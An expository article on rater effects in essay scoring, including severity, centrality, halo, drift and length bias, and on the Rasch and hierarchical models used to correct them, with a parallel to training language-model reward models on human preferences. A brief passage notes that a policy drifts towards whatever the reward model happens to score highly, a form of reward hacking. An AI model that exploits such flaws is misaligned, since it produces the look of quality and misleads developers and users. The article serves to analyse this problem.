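# Rater drift, halo, and length and fluency bias in essay scoring and in reward models

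## How people score writing and how their judgments train a reward model

Testing programmes call the people who score essays raters, and researchers in educational measurement use the term "rater effects" for the patterns that raters add to the scores. Some raters are harsher than others on work of the same quality. Some let a general impression of an essay settle the score on every criterion, which is called halo. Raters can also change their standards over time, which is called rater drift, and they can reward length or polish that the scoring criteria don't mention. In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) traces concern about such patterns back to Edgeworth, who wrote in 1890 about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations.

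Developers of language models now rely on the same sort of judgment. They show raters two responses to one prompt, record which response each rater prefers, and use the records to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If these raters behave like essay raters, their recorded preferences will reflect their habits as well as their opinions of quality.

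### Scoring essays at scale

A testing programme starts with a construct, the knowledge or skill that the test is supposed to measure, and writes a rubric that ties features of a response to score levels. Rubrics are often loosely worded. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, includes an invented rubric in which a level 5 response "conveys meaning clearly" and a level 4 response "somewhat conveys meaning". Two careful readers could disagree about which level a response belongs to. Programmes therefore clarify the levels with sample papers that a panel of experts has already scored by consensus.

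The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) surveys what American pupils know. NCES, the federal statistics agency in charge, provides 200 sample responses for every question. These supply the anchor papers that illustrate the score levels, the practice sets, and the qualifying sets that test new raters. The 2017 writing assessment took 112 scorers and 11 supervisors about a month to score. ETS recommends that raters requalify at intervals and that supervisors monitor live scoring by slipping pre-scored papers into the queue and re-scoring some of each rater's work.

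Raters can give an essay one score or several. The GRE essay gets a single holistic score on a six-point scale, which reflects the essay's overall quality, according to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*. The ACT, an American college admissions test, uses an analytic rubric with separate scores for ideas and analysis, development and support, organization, and language use. On the paper version, two trained readers each score all four domains from 1 to 6, and the domain score is the sum, so a 3 and a 4 make 7. If the two scores are too far apart, such as a 2 and a 5, a third reader's judgment replaces both.

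Having two people read every response is expensive, and many programmes don't do it. NAEP used to second-score 5 percent of responses in its large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones, enough to monitor consistency but not to correct individual scores. Other programmes use software. In the GRE system described by ETS (2014), a program checked a single human rater's score, and a second person read the essay only if the two disagreed, so the final score always came from people. The Texas Education Agency has an engine score its state tests first, then sends at least 25 percent of responses to human scorers, a system that The Texas Tribune dates to December 2023. For online tests, ACT uses its engine's score alone when the engine's confidence is high, but it still pairs the engine with one human reader for international tests and for state and district contracts.

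These engines learn from human scores. Wood, Nam and Li (2026), in *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*, describe how ACT's engine was trained on 8,862 essays. Software computed 39 features of each essay, and a regression model was fitted to predict the human raters' scores from those features. The researchers then set the cut-offs between score levels so that the engine would give each score as often as the first human rater had. If the raters had given too few top scores, the engine would have done the same. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, had warned that an engine that learns its criteria from graded essays can inherit the graders' biases.

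### What agreement can and cannot establish

Programmes judge both raters and engines mostly by agreement, which they measure in several ways. Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two raters give the same score. Agreement within one point also counts essays on which they differ by one point. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' average squared disagreement to the average squared disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

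Wood and colleagues report that two human raters scoring 5,128 ACT essays for ideas and analysis gave the same score to 68.0 percent of the essays and scores one point apart to another 31.3 percent. QWK and the correlation were both 0.83. That rate of exact agreement is respectable, since NCES recorded between 57 and 68 percent on eight of its six-level writing questions for eighth-graders in 2007. Agreement within one point is a much weaker test. The first ACT rater gave 84 percent of the essays a 3, 4 or 5, so someone who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would have come within a point of that rater 84 percent of the time, but with a QWK of zero.

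Correlation has a different weakness, in that a constant difference in harshness between raters doesn't affect it. If one rater gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher colleague gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1. Agreement within one point is also perfect, and QWK is 0.71, just above the 0.70 that Wood and colleagues cite as the industry minimum for operational use of an engine. Only exact agreement, which is zero, and the gap between the averages reveal the difference, so it makes sense to report the difference in means separately, as Wood and colleagues do. They find no gap between the first and second human ratings, but each set of ratings presumably pools many people, so individual raters could still differ a good deal in severity.

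A mistake that every rater makes is harder to catch because all of these statistics compare raters with one another. In an invented example, two raters score four essays by length without realising it.

| Essay | Words | Expert panel | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 380 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 520 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The raters agree on every essay, so their correlation and QWK are both 1. But they match the panel on only two of the four essays, and their scores correlate with the panel's at 0.2. They mark down the best essay and give the top score to a middling one. ETS notes in a footnote that an error common to all raters never appears as a difference between any two raters' scores. Eckes calls it a paradox that raters can show high consensus and high consistency but low accuracy. The usual safeguard is to compare the raters' scores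 with experts' scores, which works as long as the experts don't make the same error.

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistent scores would be across raters, occasions and versions of the test. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores and the ways they use them. The raters in the table are perfectly consistent with each other, but it would be wrong to interpret their scores as a measure of writing ability.

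Agreement between raters does not guarantee a reliable score. According to ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, the two ratings of a GRE essay agree about 97 percent of the time, yet the reliability of the writing score, estimated from people who took the test more than once, is 0.77. The two ratings are of the same essay, whereas a second sitting brings a new question and a different day, and some people will have practised in between. ETS does not say whether one of the two ratings comes from its scoring engine, so the 97 percent is a poor benchmark for agreement between people.

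An engine trained on human scores raises the same difficulty. ACT's engine matched the first human rater exactly on 71.1 percent of essays, more often than the second human rater did. This could happen if the engine had averaged out the quirks of individual raters, or if it had learned a mistake they all shared.

### From preference pairs to a reward

Language-model developers want their models to be helpful, clear or tactful, but nobody can write a formula for those qualities. Developers collect comparisons because people can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the typical set-up, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a graded scale, for instance from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Early work at Anthropic used an eight-step scale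 with no tie, which forces raters to choose. Raters can also score single responses, but most developers train on comparisons and keep the scores as extra information. Before training, they generally reduce each comparison to one chosen and one rejected response, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

Labelling guidelines, which buyers agree on with specialist vendors, take the place of the rubric. They are long and full of priorities and corner cases; the instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, are a well-known example. A small contract, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early data. Some preferences also come from ordinary users when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side. AI feedback replaces part of the human labelling, in proportions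 that companies don't disclose. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders can look up ACT's rater agreement to a tenth of a percentage point, but they have nothing comparable for the data behind the leading language models.

A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the comparisons into scores. It gives every response a number r, the reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

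P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(a) is 1.5 and r(b) is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater prefers a. Conversely, if 73 raters out of 100 prefer a, the rewards that fit best are about 1 apart. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5.

The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model altered to output a single number. Training shows it one preference pair at a time and applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b. Each adjustment raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by more when the model had given the rater's choice a low probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns whatever features of a text help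 predict which response raters choose. The procedure does not separate features that belong to the construct, such as accuracy, from features that merely sway raters.

The formula also assumes that a single number can sum up a response. Lambert objects in *Lecture 8* that real preferences shift over time, depend on framing and mix many qualities, and that complex ones can be circular. If 70 percent of raters prefer a to b, 70 percent prefer b to c and 70 percent prefer c to a, no set of rewards can reproduce the pattern, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it picks the same response as the rater in pairs held back from training. This exact-agreement rate can be high even if the model and the rater share a mistake, as in the table.

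### Training the policy

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that will actually talk to users. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats. Most versions also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

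r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β leaves the policy freer to chase reward. A large one keeps it close to the original model, whatever the reward model's opinion. Developers may go through several rounds, collecting new preference pairs on the updated model's responses. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the preference pairs directly, but the raters' choices are still what they learn from.

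The two systems line up part for part:

| Essay scoring | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Labelling guidelines |
| Rater | Rater |
| Scored essay | Preference pair |
| Automated essay scorer | Reward model |
| Student coached for the test | Policy |

The parallel between essay scoring and reward-model training is imperfect because essay raters give scores, whereas raters for a reward model mostly compare responses. A rater who is harsh on everything lowers an essay's score, but in a comparison the harshness affects both responses and cancels out. A preference for a particular feature does not cancel out when one response has more of it than the other. Comparisons also lack the fixed levels that anchor papers provide. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

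The comparison between a student and a policy is also inexact. Some students have tried to game essay-scoring software, but they get only a few attempts and must guess what it rewards. In a training run, the reward model gives an exact score to each of a vast number of responses, and the policy shifts towards whatever scored well. Nobody has to work out why those responses did.

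## Rater severity and how it is separated from text quality

Usually only one or two raters read each essay, so a writer's score depends partly on which raters read it. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give to texts of equal quality, and leniency is the opposite. According to Eckes, specialists generally consider severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. It is also the easiest to correct, provided the programme can distinguish a severe rater from one who was given weak essays.

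### Severity, inconsistency and central tendency

A rater can give wrong scores without being severe. In this invented example, three raters score four essays on a 1-to-6 scale, and an expert panel's scores serve as the standard.

| Essay | Expert panel | Severe rater | Inconsistent rater | Central rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

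All three raters are inaccurate, meaning only that their scores differ from the panel's. The severe rater scores every essay a point too low, so adding a point to each score would correct them. The inconsistent rater is also off by a point every time, but in no particular direction, so no single adjustment would correct the scores. The last rater shows central tendency, giving scores too close to the middle of the scale, so the weakest essay scores too high and the best one a point too low. A supervisor who checked only the averages would flag the severe rater (2.5 against the panel's 3.5) but pass the other two, whose averages match the panel's.

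Longford (1993), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, distinguishes severity, which is variation between raters, from inconsistency, which is variation within one rater's scoring. Longford estimates both from essays read by several raters and uses the estimates to adjust the scores. Most later work uses a different model.

### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, extending a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had devised for ordinary test questions. A facet is anything that can systematically push a score up or down, such as the text, the criterion or the rater. The model is now standard enough that the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) forms a section of its manual for language examiners. In its common form it reads

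log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where

- P_k is the probability that this rater gives this text a score of k on this criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down;
- θ (theta) is the quality of the text or, in most testing applications, the ability of the person who wrote it;
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion or task;
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater;
- τ_k (tau) is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k, that is, how hard it is to get from one to the other.

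The logarithm is natural, and the terms on the right-hand side are measured in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

If a text has θ = 1 and both δ and τ are 0, the right-hand side is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for a lenient rater with ρ = −0.5. The S-shaped function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a probability, σ(1.5) = 0.82. For a harsh rater with ρ = +0.5, the probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62. So if the text receives one of these two adjacent scores, it has an 82 percent chance of the higher one from the lenient rater and a 62 percent chance from the harsh one. To have an 82 percent chance with the harsh rater, the text would need θ = 2. A one-unit increase in severity offsets a one-unit increase in quality, which makes it possible to subtract one from the other.

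A computer program estimates these numbers by finding the values that best fit all the recorded scores. By convention the severities average zero, so a rater with a positive ρ is harsher than the pool's average rater.

The model gives each rater one number, for severity, and assumes that raters otherwise use the scale in the same way. A rater who avoids the extreme scores breaks that assumption. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, apply an extended version that multiplies the thresholds by a second number for each rater, ω (omega). A large ω pushes the thresholds apart and makes the middle scores more likely. For example, on a three-score scale with thresholds at −1 and +1, a rater of average severity with ω = 1 gives a strong text (θ = 2) the top score with probability 0.72. If ω is 2, the probability falls to 0.50. The chance that a weak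 text (θ = −2) gets the bottom score falls by the same amount, so this rater scores strong texts too low and weak texts too high, and adding a constant to the scores cannot correct both errors.

In two sets of essays from language tests for admission to German universities, Eckes and Jin found that severity and centrality were moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other. A rater's harshness is therefore a poor guide to whether they avoid the ends of the scale. Programmes that use the simpler model can look for central raters afterwards by checking how far each rater's scores depart from the model's predictions. The usual index has an expected value of 1. Values well above 1 suggest erratic scoring, and values well below it suggest scoring that is too predictable. A low value does not prove central tendency, because halo can also produce one.

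### Why raters must share texts

Suppose rater A's essays average 3, rater B's average 4, and no essay went to both. Rater A may be harsher or may have received weaker essays. The model can't be used to distinguish these explanations because its predictions depend only on the difference between θ and ρ. If A's severity and the quality of every essay A scored both increase by 0.5, every predicted probability stays the same. Collecting more scores doesn't help as long as the two sets of essays remain separate.

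Rater severity can be separated from text quality when raters score some of the same essays, and the overlap can be indirect. If raters A and B share some essays, and B and C share others, the difference in severity between A and C is the sum of the A-to-B and B-to-C differences. The errors in those estimates also accumulate, so comparisons across a long chain of raters are less precise.

Programmes can link raters with little extra work by rotating their pairings or having everyone score a few benchmark essays, as *Rating, Judges and Fairness* suggests. If θ stands for the writer's ability, different texts by the same writer can also link raters, so no single text needs two raters. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) warns against having one rater score everybody's first task and another score everybody's second. Lower scores on the second task could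 then mean either that the task was harder or that its rater was more severe. Rotating raters among the tasks separates these two effects.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for British physicians and found that all the examiners were connected. The same analysis on pairs of sittings found one pair connected and another split into 19 separate groups of data. When the data split this way, severities can be compared within a group, but the data provide no basis for comparing them across groups. Linking one test to another raises the same issue, and Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that accuracy depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests have in common.

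As a fallback, a programme can assign essays to raters at random. Each rater's batch should then be about equally good on average, so a low average score suggests a harsh rater. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, compared such averages with a full model on essays from Slovenia's school-leaving examination. The two correlated at 0.85 to 0.94 within each year. But even with several dozen essays per rater, the average had a standard error of 0.5 to 1 point on a 50-point scale, which is large enough that chance can distort the estimate of one rater's severity.

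### How much trained raters differ

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, studied the TestDaF, a German test that foreign students take to enter German universities. The 29 raters of the writing section were experienced teachers whom the test's organisers had selected, trained and monitored. Two raters scored each of the 1,359 examinees on three criteria, using a four-level scale (below 3, 3, 4 and 5). The most severe and most lenient raters differed by 4.26 logits, about a third of the range in examinees' ability. Eckes could distinguish nine or ten levels of severity among the raters.

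Logits are hard to picture, but the model can convert them back into scores. Consider an examinee with an ability of 1.92 logits, a value that Eckes reports for a real person. With the average thresholds from the study and a criterion of average difficulty, the model gives these chances, in percent, of each level from a single rater:

| Rater | Below 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
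| Most lenient (ρ = −2.08) | 0 | 1 | 43 | 56 |
| Average (ρ = 0) | 0 | 10 | 77 | 13 |
| Most severe (ρ = 2.17) | 2 | 52 | 46 | 1 |

The same examinee would probably get the top level from one trained rater and has almost no chance of it from another.

Lunz, Wright and Linacre (1990), in *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores*, found the same thing in a certification examination in which 217 candidates each prepared 15 microscope slides of tissue. The 18 judges trained for three hours and agreed on the criteria, but their severities still ranged from −1.19 to 1.08 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.74 for the candidates' ability. Candidates whose ability the model estimated at 1.0 logit had received anywhere from 56 to 64 points out of 75. Two candidates who both received 64 points had estimated abilities of 1.67 and 0.85 logits, because the most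 lenient judge had graded a third of the second candidate's slides.

A second analysis of this kind of examination found a narrower spread of severity across 15 judges, from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. Even so, Linacre and colleagues report two candidates whose estimated abilities were practically equal, though one scored 25 points out of 45 and the other 33. With a pass mark of 30, only the second would have passed.

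These studies report severity in logits or pick out striking cases, and neither approach shows how much severity matters for a typical essay. Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated this from 38,910 Slovenian essays scored by 221 raters, with two scores for nearly every essay. Their model, which is simpler than the many-facet one, treats a score as the essay's true quality plus the rater's severity or leniency plus random error, rounded to a whole point. With two raters per essay, half of all final scores were at least 2 points away from the essay's true quality on the 50-point scale, and a tenth were off by at least 5 points. Removing the severity differences reduced these errors to 1.5 and 4 points, and adding a third rater would have reduced them by about as much.

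Most of the error came from inconsistency. This does not fit well with the common view that severity is the most damaging rater effect, at least for experienced raters like these, many of whom score the examination throughout their teaching careers.

The measured effect of rater severity varies widely across other examinations. In the studies that Zupanc and Štrumbelj review, Leckie and Baird found that the most lenient raters scored almost 4 points higher than the most severe on a 30-point scale, whereas de Moira and colleagues found a severity effect of only 1.26 points in 100. Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, studied an American secondary-school examination. According to Zupanc and Štrumbelj, they estimated that 30 percent of the students would have received a different grade if the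 programme had allowed for differences among raters. *Consistency Analysis of Assessment Boards in University Entrance Examinations in Spain* reports that whole marking boards also differed markedly in severity, both within and between universities.

More training doesn't work very well as a remedy for differences in severity. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data (2003)* cites research in which strong rater effects persisted despite training and strict quality control. In 1996 the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, whom Eckes quotes, recommended training raters to be consistent with themselves, accepting that some are harsher than others, and compensating for it statistically. That advice suits the German test, where the 29 writing raters differed in severity but all fell within the broader of two common limits for self-consistency. In the slide examination, however,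 correcting for severity would not have helped with at least one judge, who used only two of the four points on the scale for staining quality.

### Several ratings of one text

The main objection to the many-facet model is that, when θ stands for the writer's ability, it treats each rating of the same essay as independent evidence about that ability. Suppose a hundred raters score one essay by a student. Their average is a very precise estimate of the essay's quality but a much less precise estimate of how well the student writes, because all hundred scores share whatever luck the student had with the day and the topic. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, point out that the apparent precision of the ability estimate grows without limit as a programme adds raters, even though the student has written nothing more.

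A simpler model shows where the mistake lies. If a writer produces J essays and each gets R ratings, the error variance of the writer's average score is

σ²_text / J + σ²_rater / (J × R)

where σ²_text measures how much one writer's essays vary in quality and σ²_rater measures how much ratings of one essay vary. Let both be 1 and let the writer produce a single essay. One rating gives an error variance of 2, ten ratings give 1.1, and a hundred give 1.01. Only more essays can reduce the first term. Someone who took all the ratings as independent would divide the whole 2 by the number of ratings and get 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

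The hierarchical rater model puts the missing layer back by splitting the process into two stages. In the first, the writer's ability determines, with some randomness, the score that the essay deserves under the rubric. Patz and colleagues call this the ideal rating, ξ (xi). In the second stage each rater tries to report ξ and may miss. The probability that a rater gives the score k is proportional to

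exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²))

Here φ (phi) is the rater's bias, which is negative for severe raters, the opposite of the sign convention for ρ. If φ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the rater's most likely score is the ideal rating. The other rater parameter, ψ (psi), measures inconsistency. A larger ψ spreads the rater's scores more widely around the most likely score.

Patz and colleagues fitted the model to a fifth-grade mathematics test in Florida, in which raters scored written answers rather than essays. In an analysis of three questions, one rater had φ = −0.25 and ψ = 0.72. If an answer deserved a 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, a rater with those values would give it a 2 about 52 percent of the time, a 1 about 32 percent and a 3 about 12 percent. Another rater, with φ = −0.02 and ψ = 0.06, would give it a 2 almost every time. Neither rater was especially severe, so checking severity alone would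 not have revealed the difference.

The researchers also simulated 500 examinees answering five questions, with three raters scoring every answer. For the examinee in the middle of the ability range, the many-facet model gave a 95 percent interval 1.26 logits wide, against 2.18 for the hierarchical model. The wider interval better reflected the uncertainty, but the researchers had generated the data from the hierarchical model, so the comparison favoured it. Patz and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a proof that under their model the number of tasks limits the precision of an ability estimate no matter how many raters score each answer.

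How much this matters depends on what θ stands for. If a programme wants to certify writers, the many-facet model can make it far too confident about borderline cases, and simulations that Patz and colleagues cite showed a noticeable bias with as few as two raters per answer. If the aim is only to score the text in hand, repeated ratings of that text are the right evidence, and the objection mostly doesn't apply. The objection also concerns the margin of error more than the ranking of raters by severity.

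### What adjustment can and cannot repair

Once a programme has estimated its raters' severities, it can replace each raw score with the score the model predicts from a rater of average severity. In the German test, two examinees each averaged 4.50 across their raters and criteria, just enough for the top level, but their adjusted scores were 4.85 and 4.03. The second examinee had two very lenient raters and would have moved down a level after adjustment. Another examinee, whose raters included the harshest in the pool, would have moved up. Across the writing section, Eckes found that adjustment would have changed the level of 183 people, or 13.5 percent, moving 140 down and 43 up. The programme based its reported results on the unadjusted averages. In Slovenia, Zupanc and Štrumbelj think legal obstacles make adjusted grades unlikely.

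This adjustment corrects a constant offset, but real raters are not perfectly constant. Eckes tested whether each rater was equally harsh on all three writing criteria, and 38 percent of the rater-criterion combinations departed significantly from the model's predictions. A rater may be strict about grammar and lenient about content, so that a single ρ averages the two and fits neither. With enough data, a programme can estimate a separate severity for each criterion and let severity vary over time if raters become harsher or more lenient during scoring. No such correction can remove random error, which the Slovenian results suggest is often the larger problem.

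Rater severities are set to average zero by convention, so a pool in which everyone scores a level too low appears neutral. Zupanc and Štrumbelj defend this convention, arguing that it makes no sense to call the consensus of all the raters biased. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to treat candidates in one examination equally, since the pool's harshness affects them all, but it is not enough if the score is supposed to show that someone writes well enough for university.

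The hierarchical model also has this problem. Its ideal rating is estimated from the scores that the raters gave, so it is really a consensus, as Patz and colleagues acknowledge. One of the Florida raters had an inconsistency of 0.05, close to perfect, when the analysis covered seven raters. The figure rose to 0.37 when the researchers added all the other scores, including those from raters who had worked under different arrangements. It rose because the added scores changed the consensus that the rater's unchanged scores for those answers were compared with.

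A shared misreading of the construct is worse than a shared offset because it changes the order of the essays. The two invented raters from earlier scored essays by length and agreed every time. A many-facet analysis would estimate equal severity for them and not adjust their scores, so θ would measure length. Adjusted measures still depend on what the judges as a group chose to reward, although Lunz and colleagues describe them as objective because they no longer depend on which judges a candidate drew.

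Only a comparison with scores from outside the pool, which Eckes calls an external frame of reference, could reveal that kind of error. Experts usually supply those scores, but Zupanc and Štrumbelj caution that there is no evidence senior raters are unbiased or much more reliable than other raters.

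## Rater drift and how it is detected

Adjusting scores for severity works only while raters stay as severe as they were when their severity was measured. Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole pool of raters, applies the same rubric. A fall in scores counts as drift if it happens because raters have come to expect more of an essay before giving it a 4, but not if it happens because the essays got worse.

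Researchers have used "rater drift" to describe changes over very different lengths of time. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used it only for a rater's progressive departure from shared criteria within a single scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability." Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, used it for changes from one test administration to the next.

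Definitions of drift also vary in which aspect of a rater's scoring has to change. Most studies track severity, but *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and Engelhard, 2007) also covers changes in accuracy and in how raters used individual score levels. Under this broader definition, a rater who stops giving 1s and 6s in the second week has drifted, even if their average stays the same.

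### Four ways a standard can move

In the simplest case, one rater becomes harsher or more lenient while the others don't change. That rater's scores move away from everyone else's, so a supervisor who re-scores some of the work has a good chance of noticing. Raters can also converge, with the harsh ones becoming more lenient and the lenient ones harsher, or the whole pool can shift in the same direction. Raters can also weigh the criteria differently, for instance by giving more weight to grammar and less to the argument, without becoming harsher overall.

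The statistics that programmes routinely collect pick up some of these changes and miss others.

| Change | Agreement between raters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One rater becomes harsher | Usually falls | Falls slightly |
| Raters converge | Rises | May stay the same |
| The whole pool becomes harsher | Stays the same | Falls |
| The whole pool changes its criteria | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |

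Suppose two raters score the same 100 essays in the first week and give identical scores to 68 of them. By the fourth week both have become exactly one point harsher, and they score the essays again without remembering them. Every score is a point lower, so the gap between the two raters on each essay is the same as before. They still agree on 68 essays, and neither the correlation nor QWK has changed. (In practice an essay that already had the lowest score couldn't fall any further, which would disturb the figures a little.)

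The one-point drop in the average should make the drift obvious. But in live scoring the fourth week's essays would be new, and a supervisor might reasonably conclude from the lower average that these students wrote less well.

A change of criteria across the whole pool is even harder to detect. The two invented raters who scored essays by length agreed every time. If a whole pool gradually began scoring that way over a month, agreement would not fall, and the average score might not change either, because long weak essays would gain the points that short strong ones lost.

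Convergence among raters is often a good sign, but raters can converge on inaccurate scores. If nine raters are a point too harsh and the tenth is accurate, the tenth will become less accurate by moving towards the others.

### What studies of raters have found

An individual rater's severity can change within days. In a 2000 study that Park reviews, Congdon and McQueen followed 16 raters who scored 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to each day's scores and found that the same rater's severity differed significantly from day to day. But with more than 500 pupils per rater, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

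Studies agree less about the direction of drift. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated raters' severity over five successive periods of scoring an essay from California's Golden State Examination, and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. Chance alone produces some movement of this kind, because the rater who looks harshest in one period probably does so partly by luck. Casabianca and colleagues (2015) studied raters who scored classroom teaching rather than texts over two years. Those raters drifted a great deal early on and never settled on a common level of severity.

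Drift can make scoring more accurate, as it did in one set of English national tests. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, analysed checks on raters of the 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds. At intervals, these raters scored work for which an expert panel had already set "true" marks. On the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced raters began 0.4 of a mark too harsh on average, and new raters 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced raters had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and new raters half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the panel's marks. Most of the other changes that the researchers tested for were not statistically significant.

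Those raters knew they were being watched and could lose the job if they did badly. The researchers had no data from live scoring, where the same people may have been less careful.

Other programmes mix expert-scored answers into the live queue without identifying them. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) uses 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to such answers in an American English test. These were short answers worth 0 to 2 points, not full essays. On average, a rater's score was 0.16 points away from the experts' score. This average hardly changed over time, but individual raters varied considerably from day to day. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, had already found significant variation within raters over time on an English essay, and the changes were similar for novices, experienced raters and team leaders.

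The American figure measures the size of each error but not its direction. A pool of raters that moved from slightly too lenient to slightly too harsh would look equally accurate before and after, so a flat line does not rule out a shift in severity.

The membership of the rater pool also changes over the years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English-language examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters were not stable, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict their severity in one year from their severity in another. The pool as a whole became more stable when the same raters returned and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them, so a pool can drift even if no individual rater becomes harsher or more lenient.

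### From one rater's drift to everybody's scores

Rater drift had little effect on overall results in the one large programme for which there is a good estimate. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge analysed scoring from 2016 to 2018 in a test used by several American states. They compared raters' scores with experts' scores on the same answers and estimated how changes in severity would affect students' results. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), the cumulative effect was less than one point on reporting scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

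Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total drift was small partly because these changes offset each other, so essay scoring was less steady than the total suggests.

Averaging explains much of the result. Suppose 100 raters each score the same number of essays and drift independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The pool's average then drifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 / √100, or 0.03 points. If all 100 drift 0.3 points in the same direction, the average also moves 0.3 points, and hiring more raters doesn't help. The comparison with experts' scores would have revealed such a shift, so the American result is decent evidence that a closely monitored pool can hold its standard for three years.

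Averaging across the 100 raters does not help an individual student. If only one person scores an essay, the score includes all of that person's drift.

Park also concluded from simulations that changes in severity barely affect how accurately essays are sorted into score categories. This is only partly reassuring, because the categories came from a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity and so had already adjusted for much of the problem. Changes in discrimination, meaning how well raters tell apart essays that deserve different scores, had a greater effect on accuracy. That fits the Slovenian finding that inconsistency does more damage than severity.

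When individual raters drift, the main problem seems to be unfairness between students. Drift is likely to distort comparisons between one year and the next only if raters drift together.

### Why raters drift

The evidence that fatigue causes rater drift is weak. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, evening-shift raters' scores were 0.012 points further from the experts' scores than day-shift raters' were, or about one extra one-point error in every 80 answers. The evening shift was also shorter, at under four hours, and raters chose their shifts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

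A stronger design comes from clinical examinations, in which examiners watch medical students perform a series of tasks. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports that examiners scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (6.2 percent) lower late in the sequence than early on. The recordings were identical, so the examiners' standards must have changed. Tiredness could explain the change, as could rising expectations after a run of good students. Earlier studies of such examinations had found scores rising in some cases and falling in others, which is hard to explain by fatigue alone.

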